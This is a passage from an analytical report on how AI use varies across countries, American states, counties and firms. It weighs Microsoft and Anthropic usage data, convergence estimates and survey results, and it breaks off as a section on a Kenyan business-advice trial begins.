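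Misra and colleagues also argued that demand for AI is as strong in poorly connected countries as elsewhere. Microsoft has separate estimates for 111 countries. In the 15 with the lowest internet access, 23% of people online used AI, compared with 20% in the others. In Zambia, 12% of the working-age population used AI, but 34% of those online did. In Pakistan, the shares were 10% and 33%.

However, people in Zambia who already have a connection are probably richer, better educated and more urban than those who don't. Misra and colleagues acknowledge that newly connected people may take up AI more slowly. Dividing by a low rate of internet access also magnifies any error in the estimate of AI use. Microsoft lacks enough data for Burundi, so it uses an East African average of 6.4%. Dividing that by Burundi's very low internet access gives a user share of 55% among people online, higher than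 Norway's. Burundi was not among the 15 countries, but the same problem affects their estimates to a lesser degree. Some poor countries also have low use even among people online, such as Cambodia at 7.5% and Laos at 9.3%.

People need an internet connection to use a chatbot, but neither this comparison nor the funnel holds income constant, so they cannot show how much AI use would rise if a poor country got better internet but stayed poor.

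### Language

In *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries*, Microsoft researchers Misra, Zamir and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of language while holding income constant. AI models learn from text, and they perform worse in low-resource languages, which have little text online, such as Chichewa in Malawi. In 2025, the average share of AI users was 9.9% in countries whose main language is low-resource and 21.3% in the rest.

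Adjusting for GDP per capita, electricity, internet access and age reduced that gap from 11 percentage points to about 2. They estimated that user shares in the low-resource countries would be 12.1% instead of 10.0% if language were not a barrier, an increase of about 20% (95% interval 4% to 38%). Two of the three other statistical methods they tried gave intervals that just included zero. The 2024 data gave a smaller effect that could also have been zero.

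Classifying countries by one main language is crude. Côte d'Ivoire counts as a low-resource-language country and Benin as a high-resource one, although French is the official language of both. Many people in Benin speak French poorly or not at all, so the comparison group includes countries with the same language problem, which would make the estimated effect too small. But countries with low-resource languages may also differ in ways the researchers didn't adjust for, such as literacy, which would make the estimate too large.

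People also seem to use English to get around models' poor handling of their own languages. Daepp and Slaughter (2026), in *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide*, analysed about 687,000 conversations with Microsoft's free chatbot in 227 countries and territories between April and September 2024. English was over-represented in Asian and African countries, especially where models handled the local languages badly. Only people who know English can do this, and chatbot conversations can't be used to count the others who gave up.

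Short-term changes in AI use help separate other causes from income, because a country's income barely changes in a year. Microsoft links recent growth in Japan and South Korea to models that work better in Japanese and Korean. On a hard test of knowledge and reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 69% in Japanese and 75% in English in 2024, and a year later GPT-5 scored 87% in Japanese and 85% in English. Between the first half of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, the AI user share rose by 43% in South Korea and 34% in Japan, compared with 18% worldwide. But it rose by 32% in Mongolia and 31% in Laos, where Microsoft had said language was holding back adoption, so something else was probably also speeding up adoption across Asia.

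### Price and available products

A chatbot subscription at the common price of $20 a month costs about 0.4% of GDP per capita in Germany, nearly 10% in India and about 40% in Malawi. Most people can use a chatbot for free, so price is more likely to limit how much they use AI than whether they use it at all. That may be one reason Claude conversations rise more steeply with income than Microsoft's count of users does. Appel and colleagues suggest that ability to pay matters, but they did not test this.

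Scientific research may be an exception. Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026) examined 74,029 papers on language technology in *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*. They found that use of closed commercial models such as OpenAI's was only weakly related to national income. Use of models that researchers download and run themselves was more strongly related. In each year from 2023, countries where the share of papers using them was 10 percentage points higher were 20% to 33% richer. This is probably because running such models requires expensive computers, while researchers can pay for commercial models by the query, so hardware costs may be a bigger barrier for them than the price of AI services.

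China's experience shows that AI use can rise quickly while income hardly changes. Misra and colleagues estimated that China's user share rose from 8% to 20% in the months after DeepSeek launched its chatbot in January 2025. The Decoder reported that DeepSeek later held 89% of the Chinese market. The chatbot was capable, free and legal to use, and it worked well in Chinese, so it is impossible to tell which of these mattered most. Microsoft's data on China are also incomplete.

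Restrictions on foreign products may also explain some low figures. Russia and Mexico have almost the same GDP per capita, but the 2025 user share was 7.6% in Russia and 16.7% in Mexico. OpenAI does not operate in Russia. But Microsoft has little data from Russia, so the true gap may be smaller.

### Jobs and schooling

Chatbots help most with work done on a computer, and rich countries have more of that work. Appel and colleagues list this among the likely reasons why these countries use AI more, along with infrastructure, regulation, awareness of AI and public trust. They did not test any of the five separately. The effect of computer work should be especially strong for Claude, which programmers use heavily.

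Evidence on what people use AI for gives this explanation mixed support. On Claude, work makes up a somewhat larger share of conversations in richer countries. Daepp and Slaughter found the opposite on Microsoft's chatbot, where paid work was more common in poorer countries (the rank correlation with GDP per capita was −0.38). Their sample included only people who had at least five conversations in 2024. In poor countries, such people were probably far from typical, and may have had office jobs that most of their neighbours did not.

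The evidence on schooling has a similar problem. Appel and colleagues found that people in countries with higher Claude use write prompts that take more years of education to understand. This measures the education of people who already use Claude, so it is weak evidence of how many others would use it if they had more schooling. Even with better data, it would be hard to separate jobs and schooling from income, because office jobs and educated workers are a large part of what makes a country rich.

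### Income as a cause

The correlation between income and AI use would exist even if income had no effect on use. Good schools, for example, raise a country's income and make its people more likely to find a chatbot useful. Appel and colleagues say they do not know whether income and education drive adoption or reflect other conditions. Reverse causation is less of a concern, because generative AI is too new to have caused the income differences between countries.

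Adjusting for internet access and other differences is not enough to show how much income affects AI use. If income raises AI use only because richer people can afford a phone and a connection, comparing countries with equal internet access would make income appear irrelevant, even though it was the original cause. Without the adjustment, the estimated effect of income would include the effects of everything that tends to accompany it. Misra, Zamir and colleagues avoided this problem by estimating the effect of language and treating income as a background condition, so their study does not show how much income matters.

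The 0.7 slope is also a poor guide to growth in AI use. It compares countries at one moment, so using it as a forecast assumes that countries that get richer will behave like those already rich. If incomes in the Global South rose by 4% in a year, the slope implies that AI use would rise by about 3%. The South's user share rose by 24% in about a year, so most of the increase must have come from things other than income, such as better models and wider awareness.

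Patterns across countries don't always hold within a country. Appel and colleagues estimated that the elasticity of AI use with respect to income was 1.8 across American states, compared with 0.7 across countries, but income explained less than half of the variation among states. Claude succeeded less often in countries where users wrote more sophisticated prompts, but more often in American states where they did. The state result disappeared after adjusting for other factors.

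One reason is that American states share a language, a currency and access to the same AI products, and nearly everyone has electricity. Income differences between them therefore reflect other things, such as the kinds of jobs people do. But in a country where only the capital has reliable internet, AI use could be concentrated in the richest region even if people elsewhere are just as keen to use it. The national averages also cannot show whether richer people use AI more than poorer people in the same country.

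## States and cities: differences in use inside countries

People in different American states use AI at very different rates, even though they have access to the same AI products and similar infrastructure. Anthropic and Microsoft have both published figures by state, but they disagree about how large the differences are.

### Claude use across American states

In August 2025, California accounted for 25.3% of American conversations with Claude, followed by New York (9.3%), Texas (6.7%) and Virginia (4.0%). Relative to working-age population, use was highest in Washington DC, with an AUI of 3.82, and Utah, with 3.78, so people in both places used Claude nearly four times as much as the average American. California came third at 2.13, followed by New York at 1.58 and Virginia at 1.57.

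Only about a quarter of the states scored close to 1 or higher, because California's large population and heavy use raise the national average. The 13 lowest states scored between 0.21 and 0.42. The highest score was about 18 times the lowest, compared with a 35-fold difference between Israel and Nigeria.

A few of these scores are less reliable than they look. Someone who lives in Maryland and uses Claude in a Washington office adds to DC's conversation count but not to its population. Requests for help with basic arithmetic were 3.7 times as common in California as nationally, and Appel and colleagues suspected that some of these requests were abuse or tests of the model. By November, abusive traffic from Wyoming was so heavy that Anthropic dropped the state from its analysis.

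At the August elasticity of 1.8, a state 10% richer than another would use Claude about 19% more per person. But income explained less than half of the variation among states, and Anthropic's best guess was that the rest came mostly from differences in the makeup of their economies. Requests for help with job applications were 1.84 times as common in DC as nationally. People in Hawaii asked for help with tourism tasks at twice the rate of other Americans, and finance tasks were unusually common in New York. Anthropic was somewhat surprised that coding did not dominate in the states with the highest use.

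### Jobs as a predictor

Anthropic tested this guess with the November 2025 data. The share of a state's workers in computing and mathematical occupations explained nearly two-thirds of the variation in AUI. Appel and colleagues reported that each 1% increase in that share was associated with 0.36% more Claude use per person.

Those two numbers do not fit together well. If the share of such workers were six times as high in one state as in another, an elasticity of 0.36 would make Claude use less than twice as high, which is too small a difference to account for most of the spread among states. The figures would fit if 0.36 were the effect of one percentage point instead of 1%. A state where 5% of workers are in these occupations would then have roughly 40% more use than a state where 4% are. The regression probably found this percentage-point effect.

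The pattern also holds for other occupations. Claude use is higher in states with more people in the arts and media, and lower in states with more people in transport. To measure this, Appel and colleagues compared each state's mix of occupations with the mix of tasks in Claude conversations worldwide, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ p × ln(p / q)

Here p is an occupation group's share of the state's workers, q is the share of Claude use that matches that group's tasks, and the sum runs over all the groups. D is zero if the two sets of shares are identical and grows as they diverge. If programming makes up 40% of Claude use and everything else 60%, a state where 4% of workers are programmers has a D of 0.36, and a state where 8% are has a D of 0.26. States with a lower D tended to have higher use.

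Income may still matter. The same report found that GDP per capita correlated strongly with AUI among states, and the two explanations overlap because programmers are well paid. Programmers favour Claude, so it would be better to test whether jobs predict the use of AI products in general, which Microsoft's data can help to do.

### How fast states are converging

Between August and November 2025, the Gini coefficient for Claude use across states fell from 0.37 to 0.32, or about 14%. Appel and colleagues pointed out that if it kept falling by 0.05 every three months, use would be equal in roughly two years. If it instead kept falling by about 14% every three months, a more cautious assumption, it would take about four years to shrink by 90%.

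Their main estimate comes from Anthropic's convergence model, which multiplies the logarithm of each state's score by a fixed factor, β, every quarter:

ln(AUI next quarter) = β × ln(AUI this quarter)

ln(AUI) measures how far a state is from parity. It is zero for a state with a score of 1, positive for states above 1 and negative for states below. Utah's score of 3.78 has a logarithm of 1.33. If β is 0.77, the logarithm falls to 1.02 after one quarter, which corresponds to a score of 2.8. A state that starts at 0.21 would rise to 0.30 over the same quarter. After n quarters, the remaining gap in ln(AUI) is βⁿ of the original, so 90% of the gap has closed when βⁿ = 0.1, which gives n = ln(0.1) / ln(β).

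| Factor per quarter | Half of the gap closes in | 90% of the gap closes in | Utah's score after one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.77 | 8 months | 2.2 years | 1.6 |
| 0.89 | 1.5 years | 4.9 years | 2.3 |
| 0.99 | 17 years | 57 years | 3.6 |

Anthropic estimated the first two factors from the state data and used them to claim that states could reach parity in two to five years. The third is its benchmark for twentieth-century technologies, which took around 50 years to spread fully across the country. The model never reaches exact parity, so "parity" here means that about 90% of the gap has closed.

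Appel and colleagues got 0.77 by regressing each state's November score on its August score, both in logarithms. Random errors bias this kind of estimate toward fast convergence. For example, two states could have the same normal level of use, which doesn't change, but one has an unusually busy week in August and the other an unusually quiet one. When both are back to normal in November, the first seems to have fallen toward the average and the second to have risen toward it, and the regression counts both movements as convergence.

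To correct for this, Appel and colleagues used an instrument, a quantity that helps predict the August scores but is unrelated to chance fluctuations in the August week. Their instrument was the match between a state's workforce and Claude's typical tasks. They predicted each state's August score from this match, then measured how November scores varied with the predictions instead of the measured August scores. A burst of unusual traffic in August raises a state's measured score but not its predicted one, so its disappearance by November no longer looks like convergence. This method gave a factor of 0.89, or 0.86 if states are weighted by working-age population.

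The corrected estimates show slower convergence but are much less certain. Only the estimate of 0.89 is statistically distinguishable from 1, the value for no convergence, and only at the lenient 10% level. Three months of data are too few to rule out that the gap among states was closing no faster than it did for earlier technologies.

Sampling error probably explains little of the difference between 0.77 and 0.89. The August sample contained about 216,000 American conversations. Even a state with only 100, Anthropic's minimum, would have a typical error of about 10%, and most states had far more conversations. By a rough calculation, the difference would require errors of about 25% in a typical state's August score. Such errors could come from abusive traffic or from students being away in August. Alternatively, the part of the gap linked to jobs may be closing more slowly than the rest.

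The instrument cannot correct for programmers moving to Claude Code, because this lowers measured use most in the states with the most programmers, the same states that the instrument identifies as likely leaders. Some of the measured convergence may therefore reflect coding work that is no longer counted.

The workforce finding also casts doubt on the model's assumption that all states are heading for an AUI of 1. If Claude remains most useful for certain jobs, states with many of those jobs should keep using it more. States might then converge quickly for a while but stop well short of parity.

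In February 2026, Anthropic found that convergence between states had continued but slowed. The share of population-adjusted use in the five states with the highest use per person had fallen from 30% in August to 24%. If use per person were equal across states, the top five would account for about 10%. The top ten states' share had fallen from 40% to 38% since November. The Gini coefficient was lower than in August, though the main text of the report does not give the new value. Anthropic now estimated that states would reach parity in five to nine years, rather than two to five, which corresponds to a factor of about 0.89 to 0.94 per quarter.

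The fall in the top five's share could have come entirely from DC and Utah, which together have just over 1% of the US population. If both had dropped from 3.8 to about 2.1 while every other state stayed the same, the share would have fallen from 30% to 24%. But the convergence between August and November was broader, since weighting states by workforce size gave nearly the same factor, 0.76 instead of 0.77. Anthropic's main text for June 2026 has no newer estimate for states.

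### Microsoft's county estimates

*Measuring AI Diffusion Across U.S. Geographies* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates the AI user share for every American county. Its figures cover ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Copilot and other services, so they depend much less on the popularity of one product than Anthropic's figures do.

As in Microsoft's country estimates, they started with the share of regular Windows users who use AI services. Many counties have too few such people for a reliable figure, so a statistical model blends the county's own data with other information:

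logit(µ) = national baseline + age mix and county type + state effect + neighbouring counties + noise

Here µ is the county's rate of use, and logit(µ), which equals ln(µ / (1 − µ)), keeps the estimate between 0% and 100%. The more data a county has, the more its estimate depends on that data. The estimate for New York County depends largely on local data, while the one for Harding County in New Mexico, which has 635 people, depends almost entirely on its neighbours, age mix and county type. For 268 of the 3,143 counties, where the data looked unreliable, the researchers used a simpler estimate from age and state. They then adjusted every county's estimate for access to computers, phones and broadband, and scaled the results so that the national average matched Microsoft's figure of about 31%.

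As a check, Misra and colleagues removed each state in turn and predicted its counties from national patterns alone. Among 1,602 large counties, the predictions differed from the full estimates by two percentage points on average. Age and county type therefore predict the estimates well, but this does not show that the estimates are correct, because both sets of figures come from the same model. No independent county figures exist to test the estimates against.

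According to Fortune (2026), the user share was highest in DC, at 40.6%, followed by Maryland (36.5%), Utah (35.9%) and Texas (35.4%). West Virginia had the lowest, at 20.8%. The highest share was about twice the lowest, compared with an 18-fold difference for Claude. DC and Utah rank near the top in both datasets, which suggests that unusual traffic or one company's customer base does not fully explain their high Claude scores.

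The gap between California and Texas differs greatly between the two datasets. Microsoft put California slightly behind Texas, at 34.1%, which surprised Juan Lavista Ferres, one of the report's authors. In Anthropic's August 2025 data, Texas scored between 0.71 and 0.88, and Californians used Claude roughly two and a half to three times as much per person as Texans. Californians may use AI more heavily or prefer Claude. The Microsoft data may also undercount them, since many people in the technology industry work on Apple computers.

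Misra and colleagues also compared each county's user share with its mix of industries. Use was higher where more people worked in professional and technical services, information, finance or health care, and lower where more worked in manufacturing, farming, construction or mining. These differences held after the researchers adjusted for income, age and how urban the county is. This supports Anthropic's finding that jobs matter beyond their link with income, and shows that the pattern is not limited to Claude or to programmers. However, the researchers tested industries one at a time, so the results do not show which matters most.

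### Cities, college towns and rural counties

The AI user share was 32.9% in metropolitan counties, 21.8% in counties with smaller towns, and 16.2% in rural counties, which have fewer than 5,000 urban residents. People in metropolitan counties were about twice as likely to use AI as people in rural ones. By Microsoft's figures, people in the Global North were 1.8 times as likely to use AI as people in the Global South in the same quarter, a slightly smaller gap.

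The rural estimate of 16.2% is among the least reliable in the dataset. Rural counties have the least data, so the model relies partly on the assumption that they behave like other places with similar populations. The adjustments for broadband and devices also lower their figures. These steps are reasonable, since poor connections limit use, but they make the estimate partly a prediction.

Microsoft's *United States AI adoption shows steady growth, but distribution remains uneven* suggests that uneven use helps explain why the country ranks only 21st in the world in AI adoption. The effect of the urban–rural gap must be small, because metropolitan counties have well over four-fifths of the working-age population. If every county reached the metropolitan rate, the national rate would rise by less than two percentage points, to 32.9%, still far below the rates in France and Norway.

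AI use varies among cities as well as between urban and rural areas. In Minnesota, Axios (2026) reported a user share of 28.4% in metropolitan counties and 13.1% in rural ones, both lower than the national shares for such counties. Among the 35 largest metropolitan areas, Washington ranked first, and Dallas, Houston, Miami and Atlanta were also near the top. Many of the lower-ranked cities were older industrial ones. A city's size explained little of its rank, and the leaders included several places that are not traditional technology centres. Attitudes may also matter, as Axios' *AI adoption splits along urban-rural lines* (2026) attributes part of the urban–rural gap to differences in trust.

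College towns had the highest use. Route Fifty's *Report shows steady, yet uneven, AI adoption across US* (2026) lists Williamsburg, Virginia, at 73.2%, Harrisonburg, Virginia, at 67.5%, and Madison County, Idaho, at 67.2%. All three have universities, and nearly half of Madison County's residents are aged 18 to 24. The exact numbers may be unreliable because these places are small, and Misra and colleagues name tourism, which is important in Williamsburg, as a source of error.

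The link with age extends beyond these few towns. Counties with a high share of 18- to 24-year-olds had an average user share of 28.6%, compared with 20.3% in other counties. Both averages are below the national 31%, presumably because they count every county equally, regardless of population. Much of the use in college towns is probably coursework, and graduates may later take their skills to large cities where they find work, which would help those cities more than the college towns.

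Regional gaps are probably wider in poorer countries. The four Indian states that account for more than half of the country's Claude use have only about a fifth of its population, so their use per person is at least four times that of the rest of India. In the United States, the five states with the most Claude conversations had 50% of the country's use and 38% of its working-age population in November 2025, so their use per person was about 1.6 times that of the other states. The comparison is inexact because the groups of states differ in size, but the difference is large.

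### Equal numbers of users and equal depth of use

Even if West Virginia's share of AI users rose to match Maryland's, people in the two states could still get very different things from AI. Researchers call this a second-level digital divide, a gap in how people use a technology that remains after everyone has access. Daepp and Slaughter applied the idea to countries, but it also applies to regions.

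Suppose two cities of equal population each have 1,000 AI users. In the first, everyone uses a chatbot and saves an hour a week. In the second, 900 people do the same, while 100 programmers use coding agents and save ten hours a week. The second city saves 1,900 hours a week and the first saves 1,000, although the same share of people use AI in both.

People hand over more work to coding agents than to chatbots. Anthropic rates Claude's autonomy in each conversation on a scale from 1 to 5, and its June 2026 report found that the average was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in chat and Cowork. About two-thirds of that difference came from people delegating more on the same kind of task. Anthropic also found that Opus, its most capable class of model at the time, was used in 54% of Claude Code sessions but only 10% of chat and Cowork conversations. Places with many programmers therefore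 get more AI work per user, and more of it comes from stronger models.

Outside programming, too, people use Opus more for higher-paid work. On the chat service, the share of conversations that used Opus rose by 1.5 percentage points for each extra $10 in the occupation's hourly wage. In business traffic through the API, it rose by 2.8 points. Well-paid jobs cluster in large cities, so use of the strongest models probably does too, though Anthropic has not published model use by state.

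In American states with higher Claude use per person, a larger share of that use is for work. Appel and colleagues found no such pattern across countries. The gap between states is therefore wider for AI use at work than for total use, and a count of users would not show this.

Company-wide deployment may spread even more slowly than individual use. Anyone can open a chatbot, but a company that wants AI to handle its invoices or customer questions has to give the model the right information. Appel and colleagues concluded from business traffic that some companies would first need costly investments in their data and organisation. Large firms in professional services and finance, whose offices are mostly in big cities, are more likely to have made these investments already. But a firm with headquarters in New York can give the same system to its branch in rural Ohio, so company-wide deployment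 could also bring AI to places where few people would have sought it out.

Neither company's regional data can show which effect is larger, because Anthropic's data leave out Claude Code and business traffic, and Microsoft's count only users. States could therefore become more alike on both measures while the differences in how much work AI does in each state grow.

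## Surveys of people and firms

In surveys, people and managers can report any AI tool they use, including those that company records leave out, but the results depend heavily on who answers and how the question is worded. Some international surveys have found more AI use in India and Brazil than in the United States or Japan, while Claude and Microsoft data show the opposite.

### Official business statistics in Europe and the United States

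Each year, Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, surveys firms with at least ten employees on whether they use any of a list of AI technologies, such as software that analyses text or generates images. Eurostat's *Digitalisation in Europe* (2026) reports that 20% did in 2025, up from 13% in 2024. The 2025 share was 55% among large firms and 19% among small and medium-sized ones. Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025) reports the highest national shares in Denmark (42.0%), Finland (37.8%) and Sweden (35.0%), and the lowest in Bulgaria (8.5%), Poland (8.4%) and Romania (5.2%).

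Several national offices have since published figures for 2026. In Finland, 55% of firms used AI that spring, 17 percentage points more than a year earlier, according to Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026). Latvia's statistical office reported 18.5%, up 6.3 points, in Centrālā statistikas pārvalde's *Uzņēmumos pieaug mākslīgā intelekta izmantošana* (2026). In Poland the share doubled from 8.7% to 17.8%, though CEO Magazyn Polska's *AI w polskich przedsiębiorstwach 2026. Europa zwiększa przewagę* (2026) emphasised that the country was falling further behind its European competitors. The gap between Poland and Finland grew from 29 to 37 points, but Polish firms were catching up in relative terms, as the Finnish share fell from 4.4 times the Polish share to 3.1 times.

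The US Census Bureau asks a nationally representative sample of businesses every two weeks whether they used AI in any business function during the previous two weeks. Its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 17% to 20% did between 14 December 2025 and 3 May 2026, and that 20% to 23% expected to be using AI within six months. Such expectations have recently been accurate. In the last quarter of 2025, just over 20% expected to use AI within six months, and TechInformed, citing a US government working paper, reports that just over 21% did so in the second quarter of 2026.

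American firms seem level with the European average in AI use and far behind Danish firms, but the two surveys are not comparable. The American survey includes businesses with only a few employees, which use AI less, and it covers AI use over a shorter period.

### Firms in poorer economies

The best comparison between rich and poorer countries comes from the World Bank, which asked firms in seven countries the same questions in 2025 and 2026. The survey covered officially registered firms with at least five employees in manufacturing, construction and services. It sampled 1,355 firms in India, 777 in Nigeria, 603 in Mexico, 392 in the United States, 360 each in Kenya and Thailand, and 358 in Jordan. According to the World Bank's *South Asia Economic Update, October 2026* (2026), 23.4% of Indian firms and 42.7% of American firms used some form of AI.

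The gap between American firms and those in developing countries depends on the kind of AI and the size of the firm. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) found that 34% of American firms had recently used a chatbot, compared with an average of 20% across the six developing countries. For AI agents and automated workflows, the shares were 24% and 10%. Among firms with 5 to 19 employees, chatbot use was 24% in the United States and 17% in the developing countries. Among larger firms, it was 51% and 27%. Small firms in all these countries seem to use AI in similar ways, mostly through simple chatbots, while large American firms are well ahead of large firms in the developing countries.

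The World Bank also asked firms in the same survey when they had first started using any AI technology, and the answers were more hopeful. In Kenya and Nigeria, the share that had started rose from below 5% in 2022 to about 40% in 2025, roughly equal to the American share. This measure includes firms that tried AI and stopped. The samples are also small, so the Kenyan figure could be off by five points either way, but the increase is far too large to be sampling error.

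These firms employ only a small part of the workforce in poorer countries. In low-income and lower-middle-income countries, almost 90% of workers are in businesses with fewer than ten people, and more than half work for themselves. Even if Kenyan and American firms of this type use AI equally, Kenyan workers as a whole may use it much less.

### Surveys of people

Official surveys of individuals are most complete in Europe. Across the EU, 32.7% of people had used generative AI in the previous three months, according to data.europa.eu's *Artificial intelligence in Europe*. The share was about 48% in Denmark and 47% in Estonia, while in Romania and Italy fewer than 20% of adults aged 25 to 64 had used it. Poland's statistical office found in 2026 that 40% of people used AI, according to wGospodarce's *AI hula! 40 proc. Polaków korzysta ze sztucznej inteligencji*. Individual Poles therefore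 seem to be close to the European average, though Polish firms are among the least likely in the EU to use AI.

Surveys that include poorer countries can give very different results. Boston Consulting Group asked workers whether they used AI regularly in their jobs. *India tops global AI use as adoption surges across workforce* (2026), an article in the Thai newspaper *The Nation*, reports that 92% did in India, 76% in Brazil, 72% in South Africa, 64% in the United States and 51% in Japan. Similarly, polls of attitudes tend to find more optimism about AI in emerging economies than in rich ones.

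### Who answers

BCG's figure of 92% for India cannot describe the country's whole workforce. In lower-middle-income countries, which include India, only 54% of people use the internet, according to the World Bank's *Strengthening AI Foundations* (2025). Even in the formal firms that the World Bank surveyed in developing countries, only about three in ten workers used a computer every day. BCG's respondents must therefore have been mostly office workers or other people who are online, and such people are a much smaller share of the workforce in India than in the United States.

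This difference alone could reverse the ranking. If BCG's respondents represented a fifth of Indian workers and three-fifths of American ones, and nobody else used AI at work, about 18% of all workers in India and 38% in the United States would use it. The fifth and three-fifths are guesses, but a more representative American survey suggests that BCG's figures are too high. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen 2026) reports that about 41% of Americans in the Real-Time Population Survey used generative AI for work in November 2025, well below BCG's 64%.

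Surveys of firms also have unrepresentative samples. In June 2025, the International Finance Corporation, the World Bank's arm for private investment, surveyed more than 2,200 investor-backed companies in over 85 countries. The World Bank's *How AI travels* reports that about 40% of them used AI, including 64% of technology companies and 16% of the rest. These figures imply that about half of the sample were technology companies. If the share were 5%, which might be closer to the truth in most economies, the same rates of use would give an overall figure of about 18%.

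Online surveys also distort estimates of AI use in rich countries. An OECD survey that reached small and medium-sized firms through online platforms in 12 countries found that 61% used AI. Inc. Arabia's *OECD Report* contrasts this with official OECD figures of 17% for small firms and 30% for medium-sized ones. But sampling only people who are already online distorts results less where 93% of people use the internet, the average for high-income countries, than where half do.

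### What the question counts

Surveys in the United States show how much question wording matters. In November 2025, the Census Bureau stopped asking whether a firm used AI in "producing goods or services" and began asking whether it used AI in "any of its business functions" (Federal Reserve, 2026). A shop that used a chatbot to write job advertisements might have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one.

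About 9% of firms said yes to the old question in mid-2025. Allen reports that the share had grown by 68% in the year to September. At that pace, it would have reached about 12% by the end of December. About 18% said yes to the new question, so the change in wording probably raised the measured share by around six points, or half.

The figure also depends on how researchers count firms. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI but that those firms employed 32% of workers. NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* reports a much higher figure, 69% of businesses, from a survey that asked nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia identical questions.

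| Source | Period | What counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve, from Census data | Mid-2025 | US firms using AI to produce goods or services | About 9% |
| *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* | November 2025 to January 2026 | US firms using AI in any business function | 18% |
| *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* | November 2025 to January 2026 | US workers whose employer uses AI in any function | 32% |
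| World Bank | 2025–26 | Formal US firms with five or more employees using any AI | 42.7% |
| NBER | November 2025 to January 2026 | Executives in four rich countries whose business uses AI | 69% |

On the World Bank's question about AI use, American firms lead Indian firms by almost two to one. Comparing the World Bank's figure for India (23.4%) with the Census Bureau's figure for the United States (18%) would wrongly put Indian firms ahead, because the two figures come from different questions. American firms say yes less often to the Census question than to the World Bank's. If the same ratio held for Indian firms, about 10% of them would say yes to the Census question.

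Estimates for Poland show a similar spread within one year. The annual business figures put AI use at 17.8% of firms, while the central bank found 42%, according to wGospodarce's *Biznes szybko przekonuje się do AI*. That gap is larger than the increase in the Polish figure over a full year of rapid growth.

Questions about whether a firm or person has ever used AI also make countries look more alike, because they don't measure how often. This probably helps explain why Kenyan and Nigerian firms matched American ones on the question about when they first used AI. It does not explain the BCG results, because BCG asked about regular use. That wording should lower the figures, although respondents can interpret "regular" differently.

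### Use on phones and in messaging apps

Usage records may also miss some AI use. Microsoft's method has the least data on phones, and no chatbot company's records capture AI that reaches people through text messages or ordinary calls. In the six developing countries the World Bank surveyed, 87% of small firms use messaging apps. In Kenya, the PROMPTS service answers mothers' health questions by text with the help of a language model, and more than 3 million people have enrolled. Not all of them use the AI part, but data on website visits would miss those who do.

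The records also undercount AI users in rich countries. Official surveys put AI use at 48% in Denmark, while Microsoft's 2025 estimate was 26.7%, even though nearly all Danes have good access to phones and computers. In Poland, the official survey gave 40% in 2026, while Microsoft's estimate was 32.3%, according to Parkiet's *Polacy dogonili Niemców. Tak korzystamy z AI* (2026). Microsoft's 2025 figure for India was at most 14%. If the records missed as large a share of users there as in Denmark, India's true rate would be at most about 25%, still only about half of Denmark's.

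Phone use could explain the whole reversal only if the records missed several times as many users in poorer countries as they count. The price of mobile data makes this less likely. In many poorer countries, a 5-gigabyte mobile data package costs more than 15% of the average person's total budget, according to the World Bank's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. The records may therefore miss some phone use, but that use may be light.

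### Pride, courtesy and optimism

People may also overstate their use of AI to seem modern, to please an interviewer or out of pride in their country's technology industry. They are probably more tempted to do so where optimism about AI is high. No survey here compares people's answers with records of what the same people did, so the size of this effect is unknown.

The World Bank survey offers an indirect test of whether Indian managers exaggerate their firms' AI use much more than American ones. If they did, Indian firms should look close to American ones on a broad, easy question such as whether they use any AI, but the American share is 1.8 times as high. In the six developing countries, the gap with the United States is wider for agents and automated workflows than for chatbots. Exaggeration could explain this, since a vague yes is easier to give than a specific one, but a simpler explanation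 is that firms in these countries mostly use basic tools.

The usage records measure behaviour, not opinion, so they do not contradict the optimism in the polls. People who live where doctors and teachers are scarce may reasonably expect more from AI than people with easy access to them. The polls may also reach people who are more educated and more hopeful than their neighbours, for the same reason that BCG's survey probably did.

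### Where surveys and records agree

When the World Bank asks the same question in the same kind of firm, AI use is higher in richer countries. Both types of evidence also suggest that the gap is larger for advanced use than for any use. On this point, the surveys support what Anthropic and OpenAI found in their own records.

The surveys and OpenAI's records also both show that use is growing fast in many poorer places and that it differs widely between countries with similar incomes. Italians are richer than Estonians but much less likely to use AI. Both kinds of data also show similar groups using AI most. In the EU survey, 64% of people aged 16 to 24 had used generative AI, compared with 7% of those aged 65 to 74. In Finland, 96% of firms in publishing, content production and information technology services used AI. Microsoft's county data show the same concentration among the young and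 in professional industries.

Studies disagree more on whether people who are already online use AI as much in poor countries as in rich ones. BCG's survey suggests that they do, as does Microsoft's comparison of people online in the least connected countries and elsewhere. But the World Development Report, using data on website visits, found that by April 2025 nearly 25% of internet users in high-income countries had adopted ChatGPT, compared with 4.7% in lower-middle-income countries and 0.7% in low-income ones. Those data inflate the figure for rich countries because they count devices instead of people, and like other web traffic data they leave out phone apps.

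These errors would have to be very large to account for a fivefold gap, but Microsoft's estimate for poorly connected countries is also uncertain. Better internet access could close much of the gap in AI use if Microsoft is right, but most newly connected people would still not use AI if the ChatGPT figures are closer to the truth.

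## Field experiments: how much users gain in rich and poor settings

Poor countries could keep pace with rich ones despite using AI less if each of their users gained more from it. Field experiments provide the most direct evidence on the gain per user. Researchers assign a tool at random and compare the people who get it with those who don't, so a large difference between the groups is probably due to the tool. However, trials in poorer countries have mostly tested different tools on different kinds of people than trials in richer ones, so comparisons between the two are rough. The evidence is better on the related question of whether less skilled people gain more than skilled ones.

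### Business advice in Kenya

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, by Otis, Clarke and colleagues, reports a five-month trial with 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs. The researchers randomly chose which of them could use WhatsApp to message a business adviser built on OpenAI's GPT-4, then compared the two groups' revenues and profits.

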